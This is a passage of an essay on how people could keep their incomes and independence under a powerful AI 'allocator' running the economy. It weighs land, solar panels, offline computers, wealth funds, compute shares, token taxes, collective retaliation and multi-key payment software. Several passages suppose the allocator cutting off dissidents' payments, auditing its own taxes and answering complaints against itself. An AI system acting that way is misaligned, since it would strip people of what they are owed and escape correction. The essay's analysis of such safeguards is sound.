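People who possess land, a solar panel or a computer can use it without waiting for a payment. An authority can stop a payment by changing one entry in a database, but it has to send someone to take a solar panel. Suppose 10 million homes each have one, and the authority has 1,000 teams that can each visit ten homes a day. It would need 1,000 days to seize them all. But if 10,000 of these homes belonged to supporters of a dissident cause, and the authority knew their addresses, it could seize their panels in a single day. Possession therefore protects a whole population much better than a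 small group with known addresses. Autonomous machines could make the visits cheaper.

Land gave the farmers of Mileston a living that local employers and landlords could not take away, but few countries have enough land to do this for everyone. Jefferson wanted to give Virginians fifty acres each, while the United States now has a little over one acre of cropland per person. Solar panels and batteries are easier to distribute widely, and enough of them could run a household's lights, phones and computers.

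Some manufacturers can still control equipment after they sell it. Reuters reported in 2025 that someone had disabled solar inverters in the United States from China the previous November. Inverters convert a panel's current for household use. A computer that runs a downloaded AI model offline is safer, but it will need replacing, and only a few companies can make advanced chips. If the allocator ran those companies' factories, owners of old computers would be independent only until their machines broke.

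A legally guaranteed income arrives every month but can stop overnight. Someone who also owned a stock of equipment, which runs down over time but is hard to cut off suddenly, could at least keep publishing for a year or two while fighting to get the income back.

### Who could stop the payments

People now proposing ways to share the gains from AI focus more on where the money would come from than on who could stop the payments. A public wealth fund, like Alaska's, would own assets on everyone's behalf and pay a dividend. In 2021, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, proposed an American Equity Fund. Each year, large companies would give it shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value, owners of private land would pay it 2.5 percent of the land's value in cash, and every adult citizen would receive money and shares. A legislature could end the yearly distributions, as Alaska's can, but shares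 that people already held in their own names would be harder to take.

The United States has begun a small version of individual ownership. Under a 2025 law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each American child born between 2025 and 2028. Congress could stop paying for new babies, but to take back the existing money it would have to confiscate millions of private accounts. However, the shares in these accounts produce an income only if companies choose to pay dividends. In an economy with one giant firm, the board could stop everyone's income at once, unless the shares carried enough votes to replace the board.

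Altman suggested in 2024 that people might instead receive a share of the computing power behind a future AI model, which they could use, sell or give away. Ten thousand supporters of a cause could easily pool their shares to translate its publications or search government records. But the data center's operator could cut a user off or forbid political uses in its terms of service. And if computing became very cheap, a share might sell for too little to rent a meeting hall.

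Taxes on the use of AI could fund any of these schemes. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) call for research on "token taxes", surcharges on the units of text that AI models process. At a rate of 10 percent, a developer would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 it charged a customer. Cloud companies would check the developers' figures, first by testing the models from outside. If that failed, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort they would inspect the models' internal workings. Each country would tax the AI services its own residents used, so even countries without AI companies would get revenue.

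Developers could understate their sales, and cloud companies could help them. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same rules to a company that is both developer and cloud provider. An AI allocator would hold both roles for the whole economy, so it would be auditing its own taxes. The revenue would also go to the government, and the tax would not require anyone to pass it on to citizens. Irwin and colleagues recognize that a government living on AI taxes could behave like an oil state, and want the law in place before that happens.

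### Who enforces a claim against the enforcer

The Alaskans who sued over their dividend lost, but the governor did not run the court that heard their case. If the allocator also ran the courts, the police and production, a person whose income stopped would have to complain and appeal to the allocator, then rely on it to enforce any ruling against itself. Appointing a supervisor would not solve this, because the supervisor would also need supervision and would depend on the allocator for food and electricity.

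Human judges and police could have their own farms, power stations and weapons so that they didn't depend on the allocator. Harrington's remark that an army has to be fed applies to them too, so their supplies would have to last through a long dispute. Such a force might also be too weak to make the allocator pay the entitlements. If it were strong enough, its commanders could seize the allocator, and people would then depend on the commanders.

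Citizens can enforce an entitlement together, without a supreme enforcer. The political scientist Barry Weingast argued in 1997 that a government respects constitutional limits when citizens agree on what counts as a violation and would act together against one. They also need some way to hurt the violator. Suppose each of 100 districts controlled a power station that the allocator needed. If everyone's payment failed to arrive on the first of the month, all the districts would know at once and could switch off the power. Iran's retreat in 2018 suggests that even an authoritarian government takes the threat of collective retaliation seriously.

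The arrangement protects dissidents less well than it protects the population as a whole. If the allocator stopped paying only the 10,000 supporters of one unpopular cause, millions of other people would have to accept blackouts on their behalf, and many would be unwilling. The allocator could also build its own power stations, after which the threat of blackouts would no longer deter it. A rule that treats an interruption to anyone's payment as an attack on everyone's would help only if people were willing to act on it.

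Engineers could instead try to enforce the promise through the payment software, which might accept a change only if 67 of 100 independent people approved it with secret digital keys. No single official could then stop anyone's income, and outsiders could check that the rule was running. But the people who controlled the computers could run different software, and anyone able to threaten 67 keyholders could change the rule without breaking the code.

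People have already overridden such a commitment for what seemed a good reason. In 2016, someone exploited a flaw in an investment fund that ran on automatic contracts on the Ethereum network and drained about $50 million. The contracts had no provision for returning the money, but within five weeks most of the network had switched to new software that moved it back. A minority who thought the rules should stand kept running the old version. The dispute was over digital money, which exists only in the network's records. Physical goods also have to be delivered, and even a perfectly secure record that a dissident is owed bread does not make the bakery's robots hand it over.
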